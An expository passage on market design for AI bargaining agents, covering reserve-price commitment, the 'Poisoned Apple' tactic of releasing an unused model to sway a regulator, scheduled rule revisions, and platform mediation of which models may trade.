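An auctioneer can learn exactly how much it can charge from a marginal bid, but not from a target. Mehta and Perlroth prove that an advertiser facing competitors also prefers the target if the auctioneer can change reserve prices separately for each advertiser and query. This may partly explain why advertisers who want profit use targets.

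The last row shows what an auctioneer can gain from being trusted. If advertisers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a fixed reserve of 0.5 maximises its average revenue. The auctioneer then earns about 0.208, averaged over these advertisers, compared with 0.167 when advertisers use targets because the reserve can change. But advertisers choose based on what they believe, so an auctioneer that keeps its promises and can't prove it may still lose revenue. Mehta and Perlroth mention outside audits as a remedy. Their model covers a single interaction, but advertisers who deal with a platform repeatedly can also check its behavior over time.

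### The Poisoned Apple effect

Participants can also try to influence a revision. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes how someone could release an AI model that nobody ends up using, just to make a regulator change the rules.

In their example, Alice and Bob each choose a language model to bargain over how to split a sum of money. The regulator chooses among eight sets of rules, called markets, and wants the most equal split. At first there are four models, and the regulator picks Market 4, in which agents can exchange messages but don't know how much delay costs the other. Alice then releases a fifth model, Gemini 1.5 Pro in the simulation. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it and Bob would lose a lot, so the regulator switches to Market 8, where agents know each other's costs of delay but can't exchange messages.

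| | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness | Does anyone use the new model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market 4, before the release | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 | Not available |
| Market 4, after the release | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 | Alice does |
| Market 8, after the release | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 | No |

Refusing to change the rules would have left Bob with 0.40 instead of 0.46. It wouldn't have removed Alice's motive either, since she gains from the release in both markets. Waiting to see whether anyone uses the new model would also fail, because Alice would use it in Market 4.

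Shapira and colleagues simulated more than 50,000 such games by adding one model at a time to a smaller set. In about a third of the cases where a new model helped one player and hurt the other, nobody used it. If the regulator kept the old rules, its measure of fairness or efficiency got worse in about 40% of cases.

These results show that the effect is possible, but not that any company has tried it. The payoffs are estimates from a statistical model fitted to earlier games, and some of the differences are small. The published formula also adds a fixed effect for the market to a fixed effect for the pair of models. That formula alone would produce the same equilibria in every market, but the players choose different models in Markets 4 and 8, so the description of the estimates seems incomplete.

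### Scheduled revisions and control over which agents take part

Shapira and colleagues conclude that market rules must adapt to new models, while Mehta and Perlroth's results favour committing to the rules. As a compromise, Chen and colleagues suggest changing the rules only between contracts and on a public schedule. The designer can develop and test a new rule in the meantime, and should keep the old one if the new rule is no longer an improvement under these restrictions.

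A schedule doesn't solve Mehta and Perlroth's problem if the auctioneer uses an advertiser's bids this month to set that advertiser's reserve price next month. The auctioneer should also promise not to do this, and advertisers can check whether it keeps the promise by varying their bids as described above. A schedule also doesn't prevent a poisoned apple, because Alice can release her model just before a review.

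A platform could instead influence which agents take part. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, call this mediation. In one of their examples, two firms can each use an expensive or a cheap model, and the second firm can also add a tool that looks up market prices. In equilibrium, both use cheap models, the second firm adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the first firm earns 4.62 and the second earns 3.85, which raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47.

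They also tested mediation on data from bargaining between 13 language models. Allowing only Google's Gemini models, except Gemini 1.5 Flash, raised total welfare by about 11%. Allowing Gemini 1.5 Flash too would have created another equilibrium with lower welfare than without any restriction. Recommending a pair of models and giving the firms vouchers if both complied raised welfare by about 30%, at a cost of about 10% of the original welfare. The vouchers leave every model available, but the platform needs good estimates of how each pair performs, and a new release can make those estimates outdated.

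Restricting the market to one provider also means that a single faulty update can affect every agent. An admission test seems safer, in which the platform would repeat the simulations with a new model included before letting it trade. In the Poisoned Apple example, refusing the fifth model would have preserved the original payoffs of 0.49 and 0.50. But it would have denied Alice a model that bargains better for her, and a platform that sells its own models could use the same power to exclude competitors. Published criteria and an outside reviewer would reduce that risk, though they would delay the replacement of a faulty model.
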